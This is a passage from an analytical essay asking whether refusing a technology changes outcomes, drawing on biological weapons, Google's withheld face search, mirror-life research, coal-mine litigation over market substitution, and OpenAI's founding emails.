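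The military case for keeping the weapons was weak. Germs take days to make anyone ill, the wind can blow them back over the side that released them, and nobody can stop an epidemic at will. The United States also had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Truman had rejected a similar argument from the General Advisory Committee, but this one succeeded.

Biological weapons were also cheap, which made them more attractive to poor countries than to a superpower. Many governments that could not afford a large nuclear arsenal might be able to build a germ weapon, and American research would help them do it. The United States therefore had a selfish reason to want no country, itself included, to have these weapons. Nixon said his decisions would "sharply reduce the chance" of any nation ever using chemical or bacteriological weapons.

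Diplomats wanted a decision too. Critics were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned the White House that his delegation would face considerable difficulties if the American position stayed unsettled. His letter appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. A case study summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to a mix of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors, so strategy alone doesn't explain it.

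Nixon gave up weapons that his government thought it could do without, so we can learn less from the case about weapons that are more tempting to build. But it counts against a common step in the inevitability argument, from "our rival may build this" to "so we must build it too". That step holds only if the same weapon is the only way to counter the rival's.

### What the Soviet breach proves

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, making or keeping such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975 without an inspection system. Nixon told the Senate that the convention would "enhance the security of the United States and the world community", according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Byron, 2012), an admiring article from the Nixon Foundation.

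The Soviet Union signed the convention and broke it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug enterprise and helped turn diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, did not acknowledge the programme until 1992, after a senior scientist had defected and described it.

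Anyone who predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union would have biological weapons whatever the United States did was therefore right. The American example didn't persuade the Soviet Union to give them up, and the treaty provided no inspectors who could have discovered this. Trusting the Soviet Union also led the United States to greatly underestimate the size of the Soviet programme for years.

It doesn't follow that the United States should have kept its own weapons. The Soviet programme began decades before Nixon's announcement, and Soviet biologists had their own reason to enlarge it, because genetic engineering promised new kinds of germ. George's work was meant to take the place of more dangerous work, but an American programme would have existed alongside the Soviet one, and it might have produced discoveries for Soviet spies to steal.

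An American programme would also have given the Soviet scientists a better excuse. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, had believed that the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme. In December 1991 he toured American sites as a Soviet inspector and found no weapons programme, and he emigrated to the United States the following year. His visit resembled the Alsos mission's search for a German atomic bomb, but it came about twenty years after the Soviet Union began expanding its programme. His belief had been convenient for someone in his job, but without inspections he had no good way to check it.

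Iraq and apartheid South Africa also broke the rules, with secret programmes in the 1980s. But most countries with capable biologists apparently didn't, so not everyone who can build such a weapon will. Stronger inspections might have reduced the number of violators further, but the United States rejected a draft agreement on them in 2001.

### The face search that Google withheld

In May 2011, Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that the company was unlikely to build a database for identifying people from photographs of their faces. He called this "crossing the creepy line", according to Newser's *Google* (2011), and predicted that some other company would cross it. At the end of the month he disclosed that Google had already built the technology. "We withheld it," he said, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, adding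 that as far as he knew it was the only technology Google had built and then stopped.

Schmidt accepted that others would build face search if Google didn't, but still decided against building it. Moe (2011), in *"Too creepy for Google" barrier somehow met*, was less reassured, remarking that if the technology was coming, someone was going to use it. That was true, but it gave Google no reason to do so itself.

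Besides his concerns about privacy, Schmidt feared that popularising face recognition might lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences, as IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011) noted. An earlier report, IT Pro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*, said the company was holding the technology back for further testing after complaints about its social network, Buzz. Google might have done the same whether it wanted to protect strangers or its reputation. If Schmidt had wanted to prove his prediction wrong, he could have campaigned for a narrow law against searching for people's faces without their consent.

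Google could have argued that it would build face search more responsibly than others would. The tool it withheld would have let people choose whether to add their own photographs, which is much less intrusive than what came later. But the police often want to identify people who would never volunteer, so a tool based on consent would not have met most of their demand.

Clearview AI copied photographs from social networks and other websites without asking anyone and sold a face search tool built on them, mainly to police forces. Kashmir Hill, a reporter at The New York Times, exposed the company in January 2020. By then it had more than three billion images and claimed that over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the tool in the previous year.

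As a rough guess, the large companies' abstention delayed face search by three or four years. About seven years passed between Schmidt's remarks and the first police use of Clearview, but abstention doesn't explain the whole delay, because face recognition worked badly on casual snapshots until about 2014. The gap was also shorter in Russia, where a tool called FindFace was matching strangers' photographs to profiles on the country's largest social network by 2016. The large companies might have caused a longer delay if they had also kept their research private, but Facebook and Google published important advances in face recognition in 2014 and 2015, and Clearview's founders built on published work of this kind.

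The effect on scale was probably greater. Google could have put face search on hundreds of millions of phones, whereas Clearview had hundreds of police forces as customers. Facebook had the photographs and software to do the same with its own users, but it didn't offer the public a way to identify strangers either. In 2021 it shut down the system that suggested names for people in photographs, although its parent company, Meta, has since brought back face recognition for narrower purposes.

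The delay also gave the law time to develop. Illinois had restricted the collection of face data in 2008, but the European Union's general data protection rules took effect only in 2018. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands later used them to fine Clearview at least €20 million each. In a 2022 American settlement, the company agreed not to sell most private businesses access to its database. Google wasn't responsible for these laws, but it was free to object to Clearview's copying. In 2020 it demanded that the company stop taking images from YouTube, which would have been awkward if Google had been selling a similar search. Glover saw the same advantage in refusing weapons work.

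None of this has stopped Clearview. By 2025 it claimed to have more than 50 billion images, and that September the American immigration enforcement agency signed a contract with it worth millions of dollars. The company has disputed the European fines, and regulators have struggled to collect them. In March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gives the people in its database a 23% stake in the company, so their compensation depends on its success.

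A rival, PimEyes, offers face search of the open web to anyone who pays. In 2024 two Harvard students connected it to camera glasses and identified strangers on the street, which is close to what Schmidt had found too creepy thirteen years earlier. The technology was inevitable in the sense that somebody built it, but how many people could use it, and under what rules, was much less settled.

### The biologists who stopped

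Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution cannot make one, because it works in small steps and could not reverse all the molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

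Biologists recently saw creating mirror bacteria as an exciting goal. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article by Stephen Ornes, describes a February 2019 meeting where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for daring ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and settled on mirror bacteria as a strong contender. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells. Chinese and European funders supported related work.

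Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute had begun work on a mirror cell at around the same time. They explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they hoped to study life with less contamination and to produce drugs that the body would not break down. Adamala told Zimmer (2024) of The New York Times that success would have meant making "a second tree of life".

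Outsiders prompted the builders to reconsider. In 2019, according to Ornes, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy began supporting research by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt on biological dangers, including mirror life. Esvelt took his worries to the funder's biosecurity experts, who brought the builders together with immunologists, ecologists and plant scientists. The group spent weeks searching the literature for evidence that mirror bacteria would be harmless. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," the evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper told Zimmer, "and we failed."

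In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in Science (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argue that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules and might fail to notice mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria would find less to eat, but some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough for them to grow on. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

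The group also considered and rejected a version of the better-builder claim. A careful laboratory could make mirror bacteria that depend on a nutrient not found in nature, so they would die if they escaped. Adamala and colleagues reply that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and that once such a bacterium existed, others could fairly easily remove the safeguard or copy the method without it. Under the test of outcomes, a careful builder would reduce the harm from its own product but raise the chance that someone else makes a worse one. This objection applies to any technology in which the first success is the hardest part and later builders can copy it.

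Adamala and her colleagues abandoned their work on mirror cells. They gave up a scientific ambition and probably some grants, but no product or sales income, and they could keep building ordinary synthetic cells. Their reluctance is still more credible than most, because they said what would change their minds, namely compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also tried to stop everyone else by asking funders to refuse such projects and governments to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

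### Funders, governments and objectors

Funders have responded more readily than governments. Ireland reports that by February 2026 several American funders had said they would not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they supported should avoid enabling it. UKRI, the British public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Wellcome likewise asks researchers to assess and manage the risks of such work, in its *Biosafety, biosecurity and research misuse policy*, but does not ban it.

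UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but no major scientific body had adopted it when Ireland wrote. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) concluded that mirror life offers few foreseeable benefits and could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, but WHO promised only to follow the science and consult. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and allow a wider range of people to attempt it.

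The research organisation RAND has proposed a more ambitious strategy for the United States. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the country would first work with other scientific powers, especially China, on shared risk assessments and early norms, because excluding them could provoke the competition that everyone needs to avoid. Monitoring and verification would come later. Nixon, by contrast, renounced biological weapons first and negotiated afterwards.

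Ting Zhu (2025), whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far too distant to justify restricting basic research now. His group took nearly four years to make a single mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, and it is still years from finishing. A working mirror ribosome could greatly speed up drug discovery. Zhu accepts that scientists should not create anything that endangers health or the environment, and he has joined more than a dozen researchers in drawing up voluntary boundaries. He declares competing interests, but he also knows the practical difficulties better than almost anyone.

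He compares early restrictions to banning gene cloning long before it gave diabetics a new source of insulin. The history of gene cloning weakens this comparison. Biologists did pause some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 until they had discussed the risks, and insulin made by this method still reached patients in 1982. A short pause is much milder than a ban, but it shows that restraint and useful research can coexist.

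Others doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects them to compete badly with natural bacteria. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes him as saying that such a microbe "isn't going to survive well." Zhu points out that bacteria also carry complex sugars whose handedness varies in nature, so the immune system might notice a mirror bacterium after all. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who supports a ban on creating mirror life, agrees that this is uncertain and wants laboratories to test it, which they could do with mirror molecules, without making a mirror cell.

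The practical disagreement is mainly about when to stop. Zhu suggests waiting to write rules until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He thinks this would leave enough time, because a mirror version would be much harder to make. RAND's strategists think there may be few reliable warning signs, and that stopping after the first successful experiment might be too late. Zhu's plan would work only if important mirror parts were still missing when scientists built the ordinary cell. Adamala and colleagues expect that the method for building an ordinary cell from synthetic parts would also work with mirror parts. Every mirror part made in the meantime, including the ribosome Zhu is trying to build, would therefore shorten the time he is counting on. The World Health Organization notes that some scientists think nobody should make mirror ribosomes.

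Ireland reported in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (July 2026) that no research group was known to be trying to create mirror organisms. This is encouraging but weak evidence of restraint, since nobody can make one yet. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts that possibility ten to 30 years away. Restraint will be harder to maintain once a laboratory could make one within a year or two.

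The group that issued the warning doesn't entirely agree on how hard it would be to prevent mirror bacteria from being made. George Church of Harvard, who signed the warning, says in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could start from work already published. JCVI, Glass's institute, says in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that the path to them "is not inevitable", because it would take large investments over a decade or more. Both can be right, because even if someone can start from published papers, funders and governments have many chances to intervene if finishing takes ten years and a lot of money.

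### The search for other examples

Three cases can't show how often people resist a technology. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects more cases where someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. One candidate is geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates geoengineering's value at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

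*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. The restraint in these cases was often partial or temporary. Some countries turned away from nuclear power while France built dozens of reactors. Britain ran a Covid-19 challenge trial in 2021, but only after regulators had approved the first vaccines. Most geoengineering researchers had been far more cautious than Make Sunsets, a small American company that began releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide in 2022 to cool the planet. Like Clearview, the company was new and had little reputation to lose.

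The project has a selection problem. Because it looks for technologies that people resisted, it can't show what share of tempting technologies people resist, just as interviews with former smokers can't show how many smokers quit. The list may be too short, because ideas that their inventors quietly dropped are forgotten. It may also overstate restraint, because a technology that people have avoided for thirty years counts as resisted even though someone may still build it. Someone also has to judge whether each technology was really tempting. People may have ignored one because it would have been expensive and disappointing, and mentioned ethics only afterwards.

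The project's definition would also exclude some useful cases. Nixon acted largely to protect the United States, and Schmidt was partly worried about laws that might hurt Google, so neither case fits neatly into a study of people who held back for the sake of others. But self-interested refusals matter to anyone hoping to restrain a technology, because they don't require the builders to be unusually good.

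### Whether AI is a harder case

A defender of the inevitability claim can accept all this and reply that AI is different. The American army earned nothing from anthrax, and the Venter Institute describes interest in mirror bacteria as academic, whereas companies can sell AI to almost any business and use the income to build the next system. Many companies, in countries that distrust each other, can build it. As chips and training methods improve, reaching a given level of capability costs less, so a ban would have to cover more builders each year.

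The dangerous uses of AI are also hard to separate from the valuable ones. A government can ban anthrax weapons and keep anthrax vaccines, and Adamala could give up mirror cells and still work on mirror drugs. But an AI model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for a thief, so giving up the dangerous use may mean giving up the valuable one too.

This is a strong case, but it doesn't establish inevitability, because profit makes restraint harder without making it impossible. Companies in many countries made money from chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, and governments still agreed in 1987 to cut production. Industry could develop substitutes, which made agreement much easier. AI has no obvious substitute, but a limit on more powerful systems would still let companies sell the ones they already have.

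Falling costs mostly help developers who repeat what others have already done. Training the most capable new model still takes a large data centre full of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. A limit on the most advanced systems would therefore have to bind far fewer developers than a limit on AI in general. It would weaken as methods improved, so it might delay a capability for some years but not prevent it permanently. The large companies' restraint on face search, which nobody enforced, also delayed the technology by only a few years.

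Regulators could limit the computing power used to train a model, or how fast the model runs, without having to separate good uses from bad ones. Adamala and colleagues propose something similar when they ask governments to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, which would stop the work well before a living cell exists. A limit on computing power would be cruder, because it would block some harmless models. It would also need inspectors with access to data centres in rival countries, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors of its own.

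## Coal mines in court

Mining companies sometimes have to prove what their rivals would do, which nobody required of Truman, Nixon or Google. Opening a coal mine requires government permission, and when objectors raise climate change, developers often reply that refusing one mine changes nothing because others will supply the coal. Lawyers call this argument market substitution, and it is the replaceability claim applied to a commodity. Courts are useful for testing it because economists for both sides give evidence and the judge publishes reasons. The companies don't claim to dislike coal, so these cases are evidence about whether the argument is sound, but not about reluctance.

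### The mine that Queensland approved

In 2010 the Indian company Adani proposed a coal mine at Carmichael, in central Queensland. By 2015 it planned to produce 2.3 billion tonnes of coal there over 60 years. Mining and burning it would release an estimated 4.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, according to Environmental Law Australia's *Carmichael Coal Mine case*. A conservation group objected, and in 2015 the state's Land Court, which advises the government on disputed mines, heard five weeks of evidence.

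The court's president, Carmel MacDonald, recommended approval. According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, she held that emissions from burning the coal were not relevant to whether Adani should have a mining lease. She also accepted that power stations would burn other coal if they could not buy Adani's, so the mine would not add to the global total.

This was already the court's usual view. In 2012 the developer of another mine, Wandoan, had argued that coal from elsewhere would replace its own and emit as much or more, as Mondaq's *Climate change objections not enough to stop proposed mining lease* reports. In the Alpha mine case, the court found as a matter of fact that refusing the mine was unlikely to affect global emissions, according to the law firm Allens. An appeal against that decision failed in 2016.

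Nobody can check MacDonald's prediction, because the Carmichael mine went ahead. Adani first proposed to produce up to 60 million tonnes a year, but it struggled to find lenders and paid for a smaller mine itself. The mine produced nearly 13 million tonnes in 2024.

### Why replacement is usually partial

The Queensland rulings treated the demand for coal as fixed. But the economist Paul Burke explains in his expert report, *Thermal coal demand and future emissions from the Carmichael Coal Mine* (2023), that opening a mine lowers the price of coal if nothing else changes. Refusing a mine therefore keeps the price higher, which leads other suppliers to dig more and buyers to use less.

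Suppose a government refuses a mine that would have supplied 1% of the market. Let s be the percentage by which other suppliers raise output when the price rises by 1%, and d the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If the price rises by x%, other suppliers add s × x and buyers give up d × x. The price stops rising when these two amounts fill the gap:

s × x + d × x = 1, so x = 1 / (s + d).

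Consumption falls by d × x, which is

d / (s + d)

of the coal withheld. The formula is an approximation that works best for a mine that is small compared with the market. The values in the table are invented.

| Other suppliers (s) | Buyers (d) | Share that others replace | Share by which consumption falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.0 | 0.3 | 93% | 7% |
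| 1.0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Replacement is complete only if buyers ignore price or other suppliers can increase output without limit at the same price. Neither is likely, though replacement may be nearly complete when many mines have spare capacity. How much buyers and suppliers respond to price also depends on how long they have to adjust. A utility can't replace a power station in a year, but over twenty years it can build something else.

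The same formula helps assess developers' stronger claim, which they often make, that the replacement coal would be dirtier. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has argued that replacing his country's coal exports with dirtier coal would raise global emissions, as The Conversation's *Why the drug dealer’s defence doesn’t work for exporting coal* reports. This is a better-builder claim about coal. In the first row of the table, others replace only 77% of the energy, so their coal would have to emit about 30% more per unit of energy before refusing the mine increased emissions from coal. In general, the fractional increase has to exceed d / s. Some buyers will replace the coal with gas, which lowers this threshold.

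### An assumption with nothing behind it

The first major American appeal ruling on the question, the Tenth Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), concerned four coal leases in Wyoming. The leases contained about two billion tons of coal and would keep two mines open, one for roughly four more years and the other for roughly nine. Together the mines produced almost a fifth of the country's coal. Before offering the leases, the Bureau, which manages federal land, had to compare the environmental effects of issuing and refusing them. It concluded that carbon dioxide emissions would be about the same either way, because other mines would supply the coal if these two did not.

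The judges found no evidence for this in the Bureau's papers. The Bureau had not shown where another 230 million tons a year would come from, how fast other mines could dig it or what it would cost. Wyoming argued on appeal that the replacement would come from the same cheap coalfield. This would have been a better argument, but the Bureau had never made it. The Bureau had written that the replacement coal would cost more and that generators consider cost when choosing fuels, yet it assumed they would burn just as much coal.

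A government forecast that the Bureau relied on contradicted this assumption. It projected that if coal cost 52% more than expected in 2030, the country would use 16% less. That is roughly 0.3% less coal for each 1% increase in price, about the value of d in the first row of the table. The judges concluded that the assumption of perfect substitution was unsupported and irrational, since it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

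The judges did not require the Bureau to use a particular computer model, and it could still have chosen the more harmful option if it had given honest reasons. They also did not estimate how much of the coal other suppliers would replace. They ordered the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force, and companies were already mining three of them.

The ruling may matter less in American courts now. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a crude oil railway decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies in environmental reviews. It also held that an agency approving one project need not assess the effects of separate projects upstream or downstream. An agency approving a coal mine might therefore leave out the emissions from power stations without having to claim that other coal would cause them anyway. This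 wouldn't make perfect substitution any more plausible.

### Two answers at Rocky Hill

In 2019 Brian Preston, the chief judge of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court, refused permission for the Rocky Hill mine near the town of Gloucester. The mine would have produced coking coal for steelmaking, and burning that coal would have released at least 36 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. The developer's economist, Brian Fisher, said that if Australian mines did not meet demand, investment would go to countries such as India and Indonesia, where environmental standards might be lower.

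Preston first answered that the company had not proved this. India was taxing coal and tightening its pollution rules, and he saw "no inevitability" that developing countries would approve a new mine instead of following Australia's lead. Replacement would also depend on prices, and he had no evidence about them. Coal experts on both sides agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand, which made a shift to dirtier mines abroad unlikely.

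That agreement undermined Fisher's claim about dirtier coal, but it also helped the company more than Preston acknowledged, because if other Australian mines could supply the same steelworks, refusing Rocky Hill might reduce emissions by very little. Preston used the spare capacity to show that the world didn't need this mine, but he didn't estimate how much less coal the world would burn without it. The two findings are compatible only because a mine that can produce more coal won't necessarily do so at the old price.

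His second answer, which did not depend on market evidence, was that the developer's argument had "a logical flaw", since an unacceptable environmental impact does not become acceptable because another development might cause the same one. This is a moral claim, much like the objection that George is not justified in making chemical weapons just because another chemist would.

The second answer is plainly right for some of the harm at Rocky Hill. A mine in Queensland would not spoil the view in Gloucester, so refusing the local mine would spare its neighbours whatever happened elsewhere. The answer is harder to apply to greenhouse gases, which do the same damage wherever people emit them. If substitution were perfect, refusing the mine would spare nobody from that damage, and a judge who still refused it because of emissions would have to rely on a duty not to take part. Preston didn't have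 to rely on such a duty, because he treated the alternative mine as hypothetical and uncertain. His ruling leaves open what he would have said if that mine had been certain to go ahead.

The judge relied mainly on the mine's effects on planning, the landscape and local people, which he found justified refusal on their own. Its emissions were a further reason. The developer did not pursue an appeal. Later that year the state's planning commission refused another large mine, Bylong, for similar climate reasons, according to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*.

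### Queensland changes its mind, and England follows

Queensland's Land Court reconsidered the argument in 2022, in *Waratah Coal Pty Ltd v Youth Verdict Ltd & Ors (No 6)*. Waratah wanted to mine coal for power stations in South-East Asia, and the parties agreed that burning it would release 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2029 and 2051. Waratah said the countries that burnt the coal were responsible for these emissions. Fleur Kingham, who had succeeded MacDonald as president, replied that permission to mine the coal could not be logically separated from the coal's use, which was the justification for the mine.

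Waratah also argued that its coal would displace lower-quality coal, so approving the mine would help the climate and refusing it would do harm. Kingham found that the displaced coal would most likely be of similar quality, with similar emissions. This finding ruled out the claimed benefit, but did not by itself refute the weaker claim that the mine would make no difference to total emissions. That claim required Waratah to show that its coal would displace an equal amount of other coal, which Kingham also rejected.

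With the invented values in the first row of the table, refusing this mine would prevent about 0.36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, before subtracting those from whatever buyers burnt instead of coal. That is far less than 1.58 billion tonnes, but still a reduction.

Kingham recommended refusal, and in 2023 the state's environment department refused the permit the mine needed. Economics alone doesn't explain the court's change of view. Countries had adopted the Paris Agreement on limiting warming only three days before MacDonald's ruling, and since then Queensland had passed a human rights act that Kingham had to apply. The mine would also have damaged a nature refuge, with no credible plan to make up for the loss.

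In England, the argument first succeeded with a minister, Michael Gove, who approved a coking-coal mine near Whitehaven in Cumbria in December 2022. He accepted that steelmakers would use broadly the same amount of coal with or without the mine. The company, West Cumbria Mining, said its coal would replace American coal and avoid the emissions from shipping it across the Atlantic. Its environmental assessment left out the emissions from burning the coal. Opponents' economists replied that American mines would not close in proportion, and that the extra supply would lower prices and lead to more coal being burnt.

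In June 2024, while a legal challenge to the mine was pending, the UK Supreme Court ruled in a case about oil wells in Surrey that developers must assess the emissions from burning the fuel they extract. A new government then conceded that Gove's approval was unlawful, but the company continued to defend it. Mr Justice Holgate quashed the approval in the High Court that September. He held that the company could not justify leaving out the emissions by arguing that other coal might have been burnt instead, and that the assumption of no net increase was legally flawed. The company withdrew its application in 2025. Like the American judges, Holgate was deciding whether officials had followed the law, so his ruling did not establish how much American coal the mine would have displaced.

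### Where the argument still succeeds

Developers and governments still use the market substitution argument. According to The Conversation, Tanya Plibersek, then Australia's environment minister, relied on it in part when environmentalists challenged her handling of two coal mine expansions. The Federal Court dismissed the challenge in 2023, and an appeal failed in 2024. The judges were deciding whether she had acted lawfully, which is easier to show than that she was right about the coal market.

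The best recent evidence for the developers comes from China, which unofficially restricted imports of Australian coal between 2020 and 2023. Australia had supplied about 26% of China's imported thermal coal, the kind power stations burn, and almost half its imported coking coal. The UQ Gas & Energy Transition Research Centre's *What lessons can Australia learn from China's coal import bans?* (2026) reports that Indonesia, Russia and Mongolia sold China more coal, and that China mined more of its own. Chinese coal consumption did not fall, and emissions very likely rose because Indonesian coal contains less energy per tonne.

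This shows that other suppliers can replace a large exporter quickly, which makes a high value of s more believable. But a boycott is weak evidence about the effects of closing a mine. Much of the coal that China refused went to other buyers, such as India and Japan, who then needed less from everyone else. World supply therefore fell little, so there was less reason for coal use to fall. David Close, who led the study, adds that Australian production did fall and that this did not lead to systematically higher prices. That evidence is more relevant, but the pandemic and the war in Ukraine also affected coal prices in those years, and it is difficult to isolate the effect of one country's production.

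### From coal to new technologies

The rulings are easiest to apply to new technologies as a set of questions. Someone who says that a rival would build the same thing should be able to say which rival, how soon, and at what cost. If the rival needs two more years, or can serve only some of the customers, abstaining still achieves something even though it doesn't keep the technology away. Google's decision to withhold face search is an example.

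Each refusal also has a larger effect when other suppliers hold back. If governments in many countries refuse new mines, fewer suppliers can expand when the price rises, so s falls. In the table, cutting s from 1.0 to 0.3 raises the effect of a refusal from 23% to 50%. Developers of a technology can weaken the replaceability claim in the same way, by persuading others not to take their place.

The formula doesn't transfer well to technology, because coal is nearly uniform. A power station can burn a tonne from Indonesia in place of a tonne from Queensland, with some allowance for quality. Two versions of a technology may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so counting the units a rival supplies misses much of what matters. The better-builder claim could therefore hold more easily for a technology than for coal, but it requires evidence about the particular builders, which Waratah failed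 to provide even for coal.

Other companies also learn very little about mining from a new coal mine. The first builder of a technology, however, may show that it is possible and publish the method, or leave clues, as the American hydrogen bomb test may have done for Soviet physicists. Stopping that builder could therefore prevent or delay much more than its own output. The biologists who gave up mirror bacteria were worried about this kind of copying.

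Other mines would replace only part of a coal mine's output, because extra coal costs money to dig and the cost usually rises as miners turn to poorer seams. Software costs very little to copy, so once one company has a working product, it may be able to serve a competitor's customers at almost the old price. Replacement could then be close to complete. The replaceability claim is therefore likely to be stronger for a company that would only repeat what others already sell than for a coal mine, and weaker for a company about to do something first.

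Mines also need permits, which is how the argument came before judges. A company developing a new technology often needs no approval to begin, and may never have to submit its estimate of rivals' behavior to anyone who could reject it.

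## OpenAI and xAI

Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded xAI, had both publicly warned that advanced AI might destroy humanity. They decided to build it because they expected others to do so anyway.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October at MIT he said that people developing it were "summoning the demon". Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A few days later he called on governments to regulate it.

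### The email that began OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world and researchers earning start-up-like pay if the project succeeded. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. Altman's email became public through Musk's later lawsuit and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

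In this email, Altman makes the inevitability claim about humanity as a whole, not just one company, and gives no reason for it. He also assumes that it matters who builds AI first and that his group would do it better than Google. Altman couldn't be expected to defend all this in a short email, but he may also have chosen the argument to suit Musk, who was a possible donor. Musk later said he had backed OpenAI because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, didn't take AI safety seriously enough.

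Unlike the German bomb, the rival existed. In 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that was probably the strongest in the field. It is less clear that DeepMind was the wrong company to build advanced AI, since its founders had also worried about the dangers and had asked Google for an ethics board when they sold the company. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk complaining in 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and fearing that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In the 2015 emails made public through the lawsuit, neither Musk nor Altman discusses trying to make DeepMind safer instead of competing with it.

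*OpenAI Email Archives*, a fuller collection of the messages, includes Musk's rule for judging rivals. In February 2016 he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be good business advice, but in the test of outcomes it exaggerates both the chance that rivals will build the technology and the harm if they do. Someone who follows the rule will therefore keep concluding that building is safer, even when it isn't.

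Altman told Musk in his first email that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". But Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows that a month later he proposed delaying their planned public letter about regulating AI until the laboratory was under way. He thought more people would support the letter by then, and Musk agreed to wait. Altman's reason is plausible, since a letter from people building AI might carry more weight. But the delay also meant that two people who thought AI might end humanity started building it and left the attempt to restrain everyone for later. The letter doesn't seem to have appeared.

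OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015 and was soon bidding for researchers. According to the emails, Altman heard that morning that DeepMind planned huge counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and he asked Musk for permission to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. By February he wanted a significant result within six to nine months. These moves raised the price of talent and made speed a goal at both laboratories. None of the founders mentions the downside of advanced AI arriving sooner in these messages.

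OpenAI's original safety plan was to spread AI widely. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told Musk in March 2016 that many agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. But in January somebody had already written to Musk that publishing everything might help an unscrupulous developer build something dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, the founding research director, replied to his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything helped recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered "Yup". So less than a month after the launch, the founders privately regarded OpenAI's openness, one of its main differences from Google, as temporary.

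### The founders' distrust of each other

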